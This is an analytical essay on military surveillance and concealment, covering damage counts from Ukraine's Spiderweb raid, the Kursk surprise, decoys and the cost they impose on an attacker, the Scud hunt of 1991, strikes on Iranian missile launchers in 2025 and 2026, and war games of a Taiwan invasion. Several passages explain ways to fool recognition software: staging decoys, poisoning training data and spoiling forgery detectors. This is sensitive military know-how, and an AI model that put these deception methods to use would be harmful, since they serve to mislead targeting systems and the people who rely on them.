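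Everyone agrees that the raid worked, but estimates of the damage vary widely. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft, and President Zelensky said in a statement that the drones had hit 34% of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's air bases. For outside estimates, Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025) cited a NATO official, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) cited American officials. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) combined official statements with analysis of satellite images. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collected counts from several groups that use public pictures and video, and The Kyiv Independent's *We went to hell and back to achieve this result* gave a range.

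| Count | Aircraft hit | Of these, destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | not separated |
| NATO official, in Meduza | 40 | at least 10 to 13 |
| American officials, in Reuters | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Liang | not given | 12 (11 bombers, 1 transport) |
| CyberBoroshno, from video, in The Insider | 22 | not separated |
| Dnipro Osint, from satellites, in The Insider | not given | 15, including critically damaged |
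| The Kyiv Independent | not given | 13 to 21 bombers |

Most of the disagreement is about damaged aircraft. The Insider mentions that drones may have hit planes without exploding or starting a fire, and satellite images may be too coarse to show this. At the Belaya base in Siberia, a scorched Tu-95 bomber seemed undamaged two days later because Russian crews had either cleaned it or swapped it for another. Dozens of analysts were studying the airfields by then, but they still could not settle whether some large, parked aircraft had been damaged. An attacker checking the results of a strike in the middle of a war would have less time and probably more to look at.

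Ukraine did not need advanced sensing to find the bombers, because the Tu-95 is a large propeller aircraft and they stood in the open at bases that commercial satellites photograph regularly. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on aircraft. An American military technologist confirmed, in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, that this was to confuse missiles that compare the target with a stored picture. By October 2024, according to DroneXL (2024), some bombers at Olenya in the Arctic had up to 20 tyres on each wing. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed four Tu-95s at that base. If pilots steered the drones all the way, the tyres would have made little difference, because a person easily recognises a bomber with tyres on it. CBS News noticed intact aircraft with odd objects on top in satellite pictures taken after the raid, but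 the pictures do not show whether any drone had tried to hit them.

Shelters would have protected the aircraft better than tyres. FPV drones carry small charges, so even a light roof and doors would probably have saved many of the aircraft. Some analysts draw broader conclusions about nuclear forces from the raid. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On*, for example, presents it as a sign that unhardened strategic weapons are becoming harder to protect, though it uses one of the highest counts, 40 aircraft.

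Russia's sensors had almost nothing to detect before the drones took off. Air-defence radars detect aircraft and missiles approaching from a distance, and a lorry carrying a wooden cabin looks like any other lorry. A better camera probably could not have stopped the operation, though a spy inside the SBU or a suspicious customs officer could have. But the method took a year and a half to prepare, and now that it is known, guards at air bases everywhere have a reason to look at parked lorries.

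### Seeing positions and reading intentions

Russia failed to find the attacking force in Spiderweb, whereas at Kursk it reportedly found the force but misjudged its purpose. Better sensors do less to prevent the second kind of failure.

In *At the Other Side of the Hill*, a study for Ifri, Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024) base their argument on the difference between collecting data, which they call the physical field of intelligence, and interpreting it, which they call the cognitive field. They think the finder currently has the advantage in the physical field, because sensors are good, numerous and overlapping, so an enemy who blocks one still faces the others. They think the hider has the advantage in the cognitive field, because analysts have more data than they can process and read new facts in the light of what they already believe, and an opponent can feed them false information.

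In May 2022 a Russian battalion tried to cross the Donets river on floating bridges. A Ukrainian drone had already identified the site, and artillery destroyed more than 70 armoured vehicles and killed or wounded almost 500 soldiers. In October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, a tiny territory that Israel watched with some of the best technology in the world. A few Israeli analysts had issued warnings, but their superiors ignored them.

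The difference between the cases may be how many explanations the visible activity had. An army puts a bridge across a defended river for only one reason, so the drone's picture was enough to reveal the plan, but troops in Sumy could have been there to defend it. If this is right, persistent sensing ends surprise only for preparations with a single obvious purpose, and it pushes attackers towards preparations that look the same whether or not an attack is coming.

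Garnier and Néron-Bancel list several ways in which a well-informed army can fail. It may misunderstand what it sees, miss the one fact that matters, or see only what the enemy has planted. It may also understand perfectly but lack the means to respond because it spent its money on sensors. A lack of means was also part of Russia's problem at Kursk. Boyer and Becker cite an estimate that up to 75% of Russia's ground, airborne and naval infantry forces were in or near eastern Ukraine. Had Gerasimov believed the warnings, he would have had to take reserves from an offensive that mattered more to him, without being sure that an attack was coming.

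They also suggested, three months before Kursk, that attackers should create "corridors of opacity" by briefly blinding the enemy's sensors in one place and moving through it fast. Ukraine's jamming and its hunt for Orlan drones come close to that, though sensors were already sparse at Kursk.

Intentions leave traces in orders, phone calls and fuel requests, so the word "cognitive" is misleading if it suggests that no sensor can detect intent. The planners of Kursk avoided electronic messages for this reason. Software that reads intercepted traffic quickly might have caught a less careful army, but it could not have detected a decision that the other government had not yet made, as is the case in many crises.

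A cautious defender can also stop guessing and prepare for the worst wherever troops gather, but this takes many more troops. In the ten-sector model, a defender who could not tell where the attack would come needed ten times as many troops as one who could. Ambiguity has a similar effect. The defender can see the attacker's troops, but he needs extra forces because he can't rule out an attack anywhere they gather.

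### Deceiving the software

Ukraine had to mislead people at Kursk, but as programs sort more of the sensor data, armies are learning to mislead the programs too. Some methods require more of the deceiver than others.

Decoys are the oldest method of deception. Garnier and Néron-Bancel describe an inflatable copy of the French CAESAR howitzer that imitates the real gun's heat and radar reflection. The American MALD, a small flying decoy, copies the signature and flight path of a combat aircraft so that air defences switch on and reveal themselves. Other equipment disguises real vehicles. One Swedish-built system covers a tank with computer-controlled plates that heat and cool to make it look like a car through a thermal camera.

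A transmitter can deceive a radar without a physical decoy by sending false echoes that indicate the wrong position or speed. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes generative AI producing "ghost" radar, sound and heat signatures meant for other machines to detect and process. Until recently, specialists had to write the traffic for a convincing false radio network message by message. A language model can write thousands of messages, including mundane ones such as complaints about late rations.

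Corrupting the training data is subtler. A recognition program learns from labelled pictures, and armies add new ones as a war goes on. If one side parks a decoy where the other side's drones are sure to film it, and analysts label the film "launcher", the next version of the program will be slightly more likely to mistake that decoy for a real launcher. Singer and Graham report that Chinese troops train both to feed in such data and to notice when their own machines have gone wrong. Garnier and Néron-Bancel doubt that an enemy can easily tamper with the data inside a secure network, and think that blocking access to it is easier. Staging scenes for the other side's cameras avoids this problem, because that side then adds the bad data to its own network.

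Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has made the strongest claims for deception of this kind. He and Marjory Blumenthal proposed "fog of war machines" in a War on the Rocks essay, which RAND republished as *Military Deception* (2019). They argue that an adversary can defeat programs that detect forgeries. These programs look for small statistical differences between forged and genuine examples, so they need a supply of examples known to be genuine. The adversary can spoil that supply by planting the telltale marks of forgery in its own real radio traffic. The programs then can't reliably tell real messages from fakes, and a sensor system worth billions collects data that neither software nor analysts can interpret.

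According to the bookseller Kraina Książek, Geist's later book on the subject concludes that the world will favour neither side but will help "those who seek to confound". Confusion can help both attackers and defenders. It should calm a crisis when it protects a missile force from a disarming strike, but not when it hides an invader's preparations, as at Kursk.

In RAND's 2026 study of AI and future warfare, Burdette and his colleagues take a similar view. They recommend that the US military use AI to exploit deception, along with mass, resilient computer networks and more freedom for junior commanders. Geist is one of the report's authors, so it is not independent support for his argument, and the team calls its assessment preliminary.

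Another RAND team was more sceptical about one kind of trick, attacks that make a program overlook an object. The attacker typically computes a pattern that throws off a particular program and puts it on the object. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found many such attacks impractical in the field, though academic papers make them look easy. The attacker must know a great deal about the program and often has no workable way of getting the pattern in front of it. Older, simpler methods are often cheaper and work better. They also found that combining different types of sensor, at different resolutions and sampling rates, weakens the attacks further.

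The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues asked how hard it is to hide a tank from a program, while Geist is mostly concerned with showing it many false ones. A decoy-maker does not need to know how the software works, only to build something that looks roughly right to its sensors. The finding about combined sensors also matters for decoys, though, because an object that fools a camera may not fool an infrared sensor.

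### What decoys cost the attacker

Armies do not publish how often their software mistakes a decoy for a real weapon, so this example uses invented numbers. A defender has 20 missile launchers and 80 decoys, and the attacker has located all 100 objects. The attacker fires two missiles at each object he decides to strike. Each missile has an 80% chance of destroying its target, so a pair has a 96% chance. His camera software and his infrared sensor each recognise 90% of real launchers. The software wrongly accepts half the decoys, but the sensor accepts only a fifth, because few decoys are warm. The example assumes that the two make errors independently.

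If he could tell perfectly which objects were real, he would need 40 missiles. Otherwise the cost depends on his rule for shooting.

| Rule for shooting | Real launchers struck | Decoys struck | Missiles fired | Launchers destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike every object | 20 | 80 | 200 | 19.2 |
| Camera accepts it | 18 | 40 | 116 | 17.3 |
| Infrared accepts it | 18 | 16 | 68 | 17.3 |
| Either sensor accepts it | 19.8 | 48 | 136 | 19.0 |
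| Both sensors accept it | 16.2 | 8 | 48 | 15.6 |

Combining sensors helps the attacker a great deal, as Zhang and colleagues would expect. If he fires only when both sensors identify a target as a launcher, he uses about three missiles for each launcher destroyed and the decoys hardly matter, but four or five launchers survive. To destroy nearly all of them, he has to fire when either sensor identifies a launcher, which takes almost three times as many missiles. Even then, his chance of destroying every launcher is only 36%, compared with less than 1% under the stricter rule.

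Decoys protect much better against a disarming strike than against ordinary attrition. An army wearing down the enemy's artillery can skip doubtful targets and return to them later, but a state trying to destroy a missile force before it can fire has to hit them too. If a missile costs $1 million and a decoy $50,000, the 80 decoys cost $4 million and absorb $96 million worth of missiles under the looser rule, which includes doubtful targets. Under the stricter rule they absorb $16 million worth, still four times what they cost the defender.

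Geist and Blumenthal's trick with radio traffic can also be done physically, by making real launchers look fake. Crews could bolt plywood panels to a launcher and shield its engine heat. If each of the attacker's two sensors then independently accepts only 60% of the real launchers, and he waits for both to agree, he strikes about seven of the 20. The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker's software works, because the attacker's caution about decoys leads him to spare real launchers.

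The example leaves out time, which usually favours the finder. A real launcher needs fuel and a crew, and eventually has to move. An attacker who watches all 100 objects for a week may notice that 80 of them have had no visitors. The defender can tow decoys around and have soldiers sleep next to them, but then each decoy needs a vehicle and people and is no longer cheap. Iran and others who hide mobile launchers have mostly relied on a simpler method, keeping them underground until they are needed.

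## The hunt for mobile missile launchers

Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 both had to protect mobile launchers from enemy aircraft that they could not drive away. Iraq relied on concealment. Its crews kept their launchers in buildings and earth-covered trenches and moved mostly at night, and nobody has confirmed that aircraft destroyed even one in six weeks of war. Iran relied more on the protection of underground bases, but it could not hide their entrances from satellites, and Israeli and American drones waited outside. The attackers destroyed dozens of launchers, yet Iran kept firing until a ceasefire took effect in April 2026.

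### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired its first Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel within a day of the opening air strikes in January 1991. It hoped to provoke Israel into joining the war, which might have split the Arab states from the American-led coalition. The American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, considered the missiles militarily irrelevant because they could hit nothing smaller than a city. His planners meant to bomb the fixed launch sites in Iraq's western desert and had no plan for finding mobile launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that commanders turned to the mobile launchers only four days into the campaign. Iraq never fired from the fixed sites, and the sites may have been partly a deception.

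Kipphut's *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (2003) counts 1,460 strikes on Scud-related targets. Half hit fixed sites or structures that might have sheltered a launcher, such as road bridges, and 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. The remaining 15%, about 220 strikes, targeted launchers in the open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a higher total of 2,493 sorties, probably because it includes patrols that waited for a launcher, found none and bombed something else. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the military blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, puts the number of those patrols at about 1,000.

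Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, but Iraq had only about 36. Kipphut found no technical evidence that the coalition had destroyed any of them, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm any kills from the air. Most of the 100 were apparently decoys, tanker lorries or other vehicles that looked like launchers to an infrared sensor. According to Time, Iraq said after the war that it had scrapped the launchers it had not already destroyed under United Nations supervision. Iraq had an interest in saying so, but the inspectors had no evidence that the claim was false.

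The hunt failed at several steps of the kill chain. Planners had counted on one to three hours' warning of a launch, but Iraqi crews needed no more than an hour to set up and fire from a site they had surveyed beforehand. In an American test before the war, crews flying the same types of aircraft that later hunted Scuds had less than a 50% chance of finding a launcher even when the testers gave them its exact coordinates. They could hardly find a launcher if its missile was not upright.

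A launch revealed the launcher's position, but usually too briefly for pilots to attack it. Pilots saw a Scud launch on 42 occasions and kept the site in view long enough to attack on only eight. Even if all eight attacks had succeeded, Iraq would have lost fewer than a quarter of its launchers. More than 80% of the launches took place at night, and many under low cloud.

Iraq fired less as the war went on, launching 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the remaining thirty. The US Air Force's official survey of the war attributes the decline to disrupted launch operations rather than destroyed launchers. Aircraft bombed and mined the roads between storage sites and launch areas, and crews came out less often for fear of being caught in the open. But Iraq sped up again in the last two weeks, and on 25 February a Scud hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers.

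The hunt nevertheless helped to achieve its political aim of keeping Israel out of the war. The visible effort against the launchers, along with American air-defence missiles in Israel, gave the Israeli government some reason to hold back.

The forces hunting launchers in 1991 did not have persistent sensing. Satellites could not see through the cloud, and the patrolling jets searched a large desert with sensors that could not tell a launcher from a fuel lorry. Their failure is good evidence that control of the air is not enough to find mobile launchers, but it does not show whether an attacker who could also watch the same place for days would find them.

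### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel came much closer to that in its war with Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025. It had prepared for years, and agents of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, had smuggled drones and other weapons into Iran. On the first night, they attacked air defences and missile launchers from inside the country. Israeli jets destroyed more air defences over the next two days, after which the Israeli military said it controlled the air from western Iran to Tehran.

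Israeli drones could now circle above missile bases whose locations Israel already knew. They did not have to search a whole desert, because a launcher has to leave its tunnel by one of a few entrances. When a launcher emerged, a drone could attack it or direct a jet to it. Jets also bombed the entrances to trap the launchers inside, and returned when bulldozers came to clear the rubble.

Iran's fire fell from well over 100 missiles in the first day or so to a couple of dozen or fewer on most days of the second week. The Israeli military said on 16 June that it had destroyed about a third of Iran's launchers, and later Israeli statements put the share at half or more. These are Israel's own claims, and the videos it published could show hits but not how many launchers survived. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026) still calls Israel's campaign arguably the first air campaign to destroy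 launchers on a large scale, and the contrast with 1991 supports that.

By the same account, Iran fired roughly 500 to 600 ballistic missiles in the twelve days and could still launch 40 to 50 at once several days into the war. The ceasefire came before anyone could learn how long Israel could have continued its surveillance. By February 2026 Iran had roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*, so its 2025 losses did not leave it short for long.

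### Counting launchers in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Within five days the Israeli air force said it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers. Later estimates rose and then fell sharply. Several appear in South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026), a Bloomberg report, and Al Arabiya's *US intelligence says Iran retains major missile capabilities*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. The latest is in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

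| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Israeli air force, in Missile Matters | over 300 launchers destroyed |
| 11 March | Israeli military | about two-thirds of launchers destroyed |
| Mid-March | US defence secretary, in South China Morning Post | offensive capability down 90% |
| Early April | US intelligence, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | more than half of launchers intact |
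| Early May | US official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | about 75% of launchers and 70% of missiles left |
| Early May | US intelligence, in Al Arabiya | about 70% of launchers and missiles left |
| June | Intelligence assessments, in South China Morning Post | about three-quarters of munitions left |
| November | US intelligence, in The Jerusalem Post | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left |

The estimates from June and November count missiles or munitions, so the figures from early May remain the latest for launchers.

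The Israeli claim of March and the American estimates of May could describe the same campaign, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose Iran had 400 launchers. Bombs wreck 100 of them and trap another 120 behind collapsed tunnel entrances. The attackers also count 40 hits on decoys or on launchers they had already wrecked, so they report 260 destroyed, or 65%. But 180 launchers can still fire. By early April crews have dug out 30 of the buried ones, so 210 are usable, just over half. By early May they have dug out the other 90, so 300 are usable, or 75%.

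The numbers are invented, but there is evidence for each part of the story. The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) reports that Israeli officials told The Wall Street Journal that many strikes had collapsed only the entrances to underground bases. Satellite pictures of a base in western Iran showed wrecked entrances and access roads in March, and new paving and rebuilt entrances some weeks later. According to Al Arabiya, by early May Iran could again at least partly use about 90% of its underground storage and launch sites, including 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. A US official told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Iran had also repaired damaged missiles.

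How many decoys the attackers hit is unknown, but past wars suggest that the number could be large. NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armoured vehicles in Kosovo in 1999, but secretaryrofdefenserock notes that NATO's own analysts later found fewer than 20 wrecked tanks. Recognition software and drone video should have made such counts more accurate since then, though perhaps less so for vehicles that are already burning.

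The missile estimates are harder to reconcile than the launcher estimates. If Iran began with 2,500 ballistic missiles and fired more than 1,850 by 8 April, it had at most 650 left, about a quarter, even if no bomb destroyed any on the ground. Yet the May estimate was about 70%, or 1,750 missiles. To have fired 1,850 and kept 70% of its stock, Iran would have needed more than 6,000 at the start, unless it added many during the war. Assembly from stored parts explains some of the difference, but it could hardly have produced 1,100 missiles in ten weeks, since Iran built about 100 a month before the war. More likely, the figure of 2,500 was too low or covered only some types of missile.

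President Trump said in early May that Iran had 18 or 19% of its missiles left. His intelligence agencies disagreed, but his figure is close to the result of simple subtraction. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, told The Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information", and the American officials behind the November estimate also called it low-confidence. If an attacker's estimate of the enemy's remaining missiles could be off by more than a thousand, he cannot know that he has disarmed the enemy.

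### Fast targeting and the school in Minab

US forces in the campaign relied on Maven, an AI targeting system from Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

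Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

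If the press reports are right about the outdated intelligence, faster software would only have brought the wrong record to a commander sooner. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but an army could easily staff the checks. At ten minutes each, they would take 167 hours of work a day, or about seven people on duty around the clock. Ten minutes may still be too short to discover that a building has changed its use, and a checker who sees only what the system shows will probably repeat its mistake.

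The attackers could study this school for as long as they wanted because it was a fixed target. Attackers hunting a mobile launcher have only minutes to look at it, and the people near it may be civilians. In 1991, coalition aircraft hunting for Scuds hit Bedouin tents, and fuel lorries on the road to Jordan.

### Suppressed but not disarmed

Iran's rate of fire dropped within days in 2026. The United Arab Emirates, which took the heaviest ballistic missile fire, reported 165 missiles in the first two days and then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three. On 4 March, Missile Matters called launcher losses very likely the reason, but warned that it might be too early to dismiss Iran's missiles. The American estimates of May make that explanation much weaker. If about three-quarters of the launchers survived, launcher losses cannot explain most of a 90% fall.

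The Emirates may also have seen a steeper fall than other targets. Missile Matters estimates that Iran fired 600 to 700 ballistic missiles at all targets during the first five days, about 130 a day. South China Morning Post gives more than 1,850 missiles by 8 April, which leaves roughly 1,200 for the other 35 days, or 34 a day, a fall of about three-quarters. Iraq's launches fell by almost the same proportion in 1991, when the coalition had apparently destroyed no launchers. The match is probably a coincidence, but the 1991 case shows why a drop in launches is a poor measure of how many launchers are left.

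Several things could have kept surviving launchers from firing. Some were stuck behind blocked entrances. Crews had good reason to stay in their tunnels after colleagues had died outside. The United States scattered mines on roads out of suspected missile bases, according to a Bellingcat investigation that secretaryrofdefenserock cites, much as the coalition had done in Iraq. Strikes on headquarters left small units to act on orders they had received beforehand, so they could not easily fire together. Iran may also have saved missiles for a long war, in which case part of the fall in launches was its own choice.

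Suppression still helped the attackers and their allies. Missile Matters assumes that defenders fired an average of 2.5 interceptors at each missile, or about 410 in two days against the 165 missiles aimed at the Emirates. If the Emirates supplied half and American units there the rest, the Emirates used 20 to 40% of its stock. At that pace it would have run very low within a week. Large salvoes, which can overwhelm a defence even when it has plenty of interceptors, also became rare.

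But suppression lasts only as long as the surveillance does, and Iran reopened most of its underground sites within about a month of the ceasefire. Destroyed factories are a more lasting loss. *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026) counts strikes on more than 40 sites of the ballistic missile industry between 2024 and 2026. Lamson thinks that Iran can still assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from parts it stored before the war, but must rebuild its industry to make new ones in the long run. In April the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iran could no longer build missiles. By November, *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) cited a Western official's estimate that Iran was building up to 50 a month, about half the rate before the war. At 50 a month, Iran would need about three years to replace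 the 1,850 it fired.

Iran's surviving missiles now affect whether the war resumes. American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran's recovery had influenced Trump's thinking about new strikes. According to Stephen N R's *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*, Israeli military intelligence warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in November that an attack could also set off fighting in Lebanon, Syria and Gaza. Netanyahu was reportedly pressing for an attack anyway. Trump has said he can wait until the new year to decide.

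The evidence on first-strike advantage is mixed. Israel and the United States chose when to begin both wars, and Iran's rate of fire fell quickly in each. Had Iran fired first, it could have launched its largest salvoes from undamaged bases with its commanders alive. That gives each side a reason to go first next time. But striking first limited the damage from retaliation, and neither campaign came close to preventing it. If the May estimates are right, bombing removed 25 to 30% of the launchers over nearly six weeks. Under the survivor calculation, even removing 90% of a force of 100 launchers would leave about ten.

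### Flying over the enemy's country

All of this depended most on the attackers' aircraft being able to operate over Iran. A satellite in low orbit passes over a tunnel entrance in minutes, but a drone can circle for many hours and often carries a weapon, so it can often attack without help. How freely the drones flew is disputed. Missile Matters presumed in early March that large numbers of them were operating "with near impunity". secretaryrofdefenserock doubts this because Iran had shot down 35 American Reapers (large armed drones) by mid-April, and there were far too few Reapers to cover Iran's mountains.

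These accounts are compatible if the United States could accept the losses. Losing 35 drones in six weeks was expensive, but it did not end the hunt. The shortage of drones is a more serious problem. The US Air Force needs about four Reapers to keep one in the air all the time, because the others are in transit or under repair. Watching each of the 33 sites on the Strait of Hormuz separately would take more than 130 aircraft, though one drone can watch several entrances if they are close together. The attackers probably had persistent sensing over some bases some of the time, but they did not have it over most of Iran's roads.

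China and Russia could shoot down many more drones because both have dense networks of long-range air-defence missiles, and modern fighters to protect them. An attacker would have to destroy much of these defences before a slow drone could circle over a launcher base. Until then, the attacker would depend on satellites, fast or stealthy drones, and sensors outside the border. Software can combine their data, but it cannot supply images for the minutes when none of them covers the launchers.

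The attackers had other advantages they might lack elsewhere. Israel had agents inside Iran and, by 2026, recent practice against the same force. Missile Matters also credits prewar intelligence on storage bases and the roads that launchers would take. Iran hit the bases from which American forces operated, and a Washington Post investigation counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at US military sites in the region. Iran could not stop the flights, but a stronger opponent might.

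Hunting launchers was in one respect harder in Iran than in Iraq, because Iran's mountains and deep tunnels gave cover that Iraq's western desert did not. A country with less rock to dig into might lose more of its launchers under the same surveillance.

Iran's missiles also carried conventional warheads, so the attackers could start the war even though they expected hundreds of missiles in reply. A campaign against Chinese or Russian nuclear launchers that destroyed a quarter of them and kept most in their tunnels for a month would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

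## Ships and air bases in the Western Pacific

Israeli and American drones could wait over Iran's missile bases because Iran could not keep them away. In a war over Taiwan, neither China nor the United States could count on doing the same. China claims the island and might invade it. The United States might defend it, flying mainly from bases in Japan and Guam.

In a war over Taiwan, good sensors would both help the defender and reward whoever fires first. They favour the defender because an invasion fleet has to cross about 160 kilometres of watched water. They reward firing first because an early strike could destroy aircraft parked on a few known bases and large ships within missile range. China would struggle to get both a surprise strike and a safe crossing. If it loads its ships before firing, other governments can see them loading and move their own forces out of danger. If it fires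 before loading them, its fleet has to load and sail after the war has begun.

### Seeing past the horizon

A ship has much less to hide behind than a missile launcher on land, which a radar has to pick out from hills, trees, houses and other lorries. Waves also return some unwanted echoes, or clutter, but a warship or large cargo ship reflects radar signals so strongly that even a radar small enough to fit on an aircraft can detect it as far as the horizon.

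The horizon is therefore the main limit on a radar's range. From a height h, it lies about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. A radar on a 100-metre hill can cover the sea surface out to about 36 kilometres. A radar on an aircraft can cover it out to about 400 kilometres from an altitude of 13 kilometres, and about 500 from 20. Doubling the height adds only about 40% to the distance.

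Over-the-horizon radars detect ships beyond the horizon by bouncing long radio waves off the upper atmosphere, but their resolution is coarse. Biddle and Oelrich, in a 2016 article for the journal *International Security*, cite an American example with an antenna 2.55 kilometres long. At the distance from China to Japan's east coast, it could place a ship only within a cell 750 metres deep and 9.4 kilometres wide, which they consider too coarse for aiming weapons. A missile with its own seeker might be able to search an area that size, but the radar could not distinguish an aircraft carrier from a tanker. The radar is more useful for directing a satellite or an aircraft to the area to search.

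Radar satellites can image the sea through cloud and far beyond any aircraft's horizon, but each one covers a given patch only briefly. Cameras on satellites and high-flying drones need clear weather. Receivers can locate a ship by its radio and radar signals until its crew stops transmitting.

A sighting also goes out of date while the missile is flying. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to travel 600 kilometres, and a warship making 55 kilometres an hour can move 37 kilometres in that time. A ballistic missile averaging two kilometres a second covers the same distance in five minutes, during which the ship can move less than five kilometres. But if the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the ship may be another 55 kilometres away, which is farther than it could move during either missile's flight. The attacker can send corrections to a missile in flight,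 although the defender can jam them.

Software can help tell warships from merchant traffic and match one sighting with the next, but it cannot extend a radar's horizon. China wants to use AI to combine sensors from the seabed to space into a system for tracking and attacking ships and submarines. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, judges that this system is still in development.

### A sea that neither side controls

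Biddle and Oelrich estimated that by 2040 China could stop American ships and aircraft from moving as far out as 400 to 600 kilometres from a coast it controls. They assumed two equally skilled opponents, neither of which could outspend the other.

A ship or aircraft can detect a radar from further away than the radar can detect it, and can fire a missile that homes in on the transmission. The radar's signal spreads on the way out and the echo spreads again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The target receives the signal after only the outward trip, when it is much stronger.

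An airborne radar therefore needs protection. Fighters can escort it over the sea, but they have no cover there, and the enemy can choose when to attack them in large numbers. Anti-aircraft missiles on lorries are easier to protect because they can hide among buildings and trees, but they have to stay on land. Biddle and Oelrich estimate that such missiles could protect a radar aircraft at most a few tens of kilometres out to sea. Adding the radar's horizon of 400 to 500 kilometres to that distance gives the limit of how far from the coast it can see while the missiles protect it.

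The same reasoning applies to the United States and its allies, so each side can keep the other away from its own coast. The contested zone between them covers much of the South and East China Seas, and neither side's ships and aircraft can move safely there. Most of Japan and all of the Philippines are outside the area from which China can keep the other side away. Taiwan is well inside that area, as its most distant point is 390 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

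Biddle and Oelrich expect Taiwan's missiles to inflict prohibitive losses on an invasion force, because invading troops need supply ships for as long as they fight. But China could sink the merchant ships that supply Taiwan. They think a blockade would become China's best option, partly because it would kill fewer people than bombing. Even if China sank 100 container ships and killed everyone aboard, fewer than 2,000 sailors would die. Weapons that only deny movement can therefore help a state that wants to change who governs an island.

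CSIS, an American research organisation, has since war-gamed a blockade. Mark Cancian, who co-led the game, said at the report's launch that many scenarios produced huge convoy battles like those of the Second World War (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025).

The 400-to-600-kilometre limit applies to moving targets. A missile needs only a runway's coordinates to hit it, and Biddle and Oelrich expected fixed targets to become steadily harder to defend. They thought a Chinese surprise attack could destroy America's fixed bases in the region, the aircraft parked on them, American satellites and many of the ships nearby, but would miss the mobile missiles that had left their bases. These missiles could shoot down the radar aircraft that China would need to send further out, so the attack would cause enormous damage without giving China control of the sea.

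This forecast also depends on American choices. Biddle and Oelrich say the United States needs a missile that can hit radar aircraft from at least 600 kilometres, about four times the reported range of the missile it had at the time. It must also be able to destroy Chinese radar satellites. If those satellites survived, China might eventually threaten ships as far out as Guam.

### Invading Taiwan 24 times

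The best-known public war game of an invasion is set in 2026. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran it 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*, using fixed rules instead of an umpire's judgement. The rules came from history, such as the rate at which armies landed supplies in Normandy, on Okinawa and in the Falklands, or from calculation, such as how many missiles it takes to cover an airfield. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

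Every run began with a Chinese bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. In the three runs with the most likely assumptions, the invasion still failed. China landed 37 battalions on average, but American aircraft and submarines and Taiwanese shore missiles sank at least 90% of its landing fleet. In two of these runs, the troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, they took the port of Tainan but could not use it.

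Average losses were heavy on every side. The pessimistic runs used assumptions that favoured China, such as a late American entry into the war.

| Average losses | Base runs | Pessimistic runs |
|---|---|---|
| American combat aircraft | 270 | 484 |
| Japanese combat aircraft | 112 | 161 |
| Chinese combat aircraft | 155 | 327 |
| American ships | 17 | 14 |
| Japanese ships | 26 | 14 |
| Chinese ships | 138 | 113 |

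In the base runs, about 90% of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground, so the quality of their fighters in air combat hardly mattered. The United States also lost two aircraft carriers in each of these runs, partly because the scenario placed them off Okinawa at the start to deter China. Cancian and colleagues therefore advise against sending forces forward in a crisis. Clingendael described the same problem with NATO troops in the Baltic States.

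China's bombardment achieved a great deal but did not win the war, which fits Biddle and Oelrich's forecast. None of the pessimistic runs gave China a clear victory, but most ended in stalemate, with Chinese troops holding an average of 17% of the island. Waiting until the day of the invasion to mobilise helped China considerably, because more of its troops got ashore before American attacks began. Early warning was therefore very valuable to the defenders if they acted on it.

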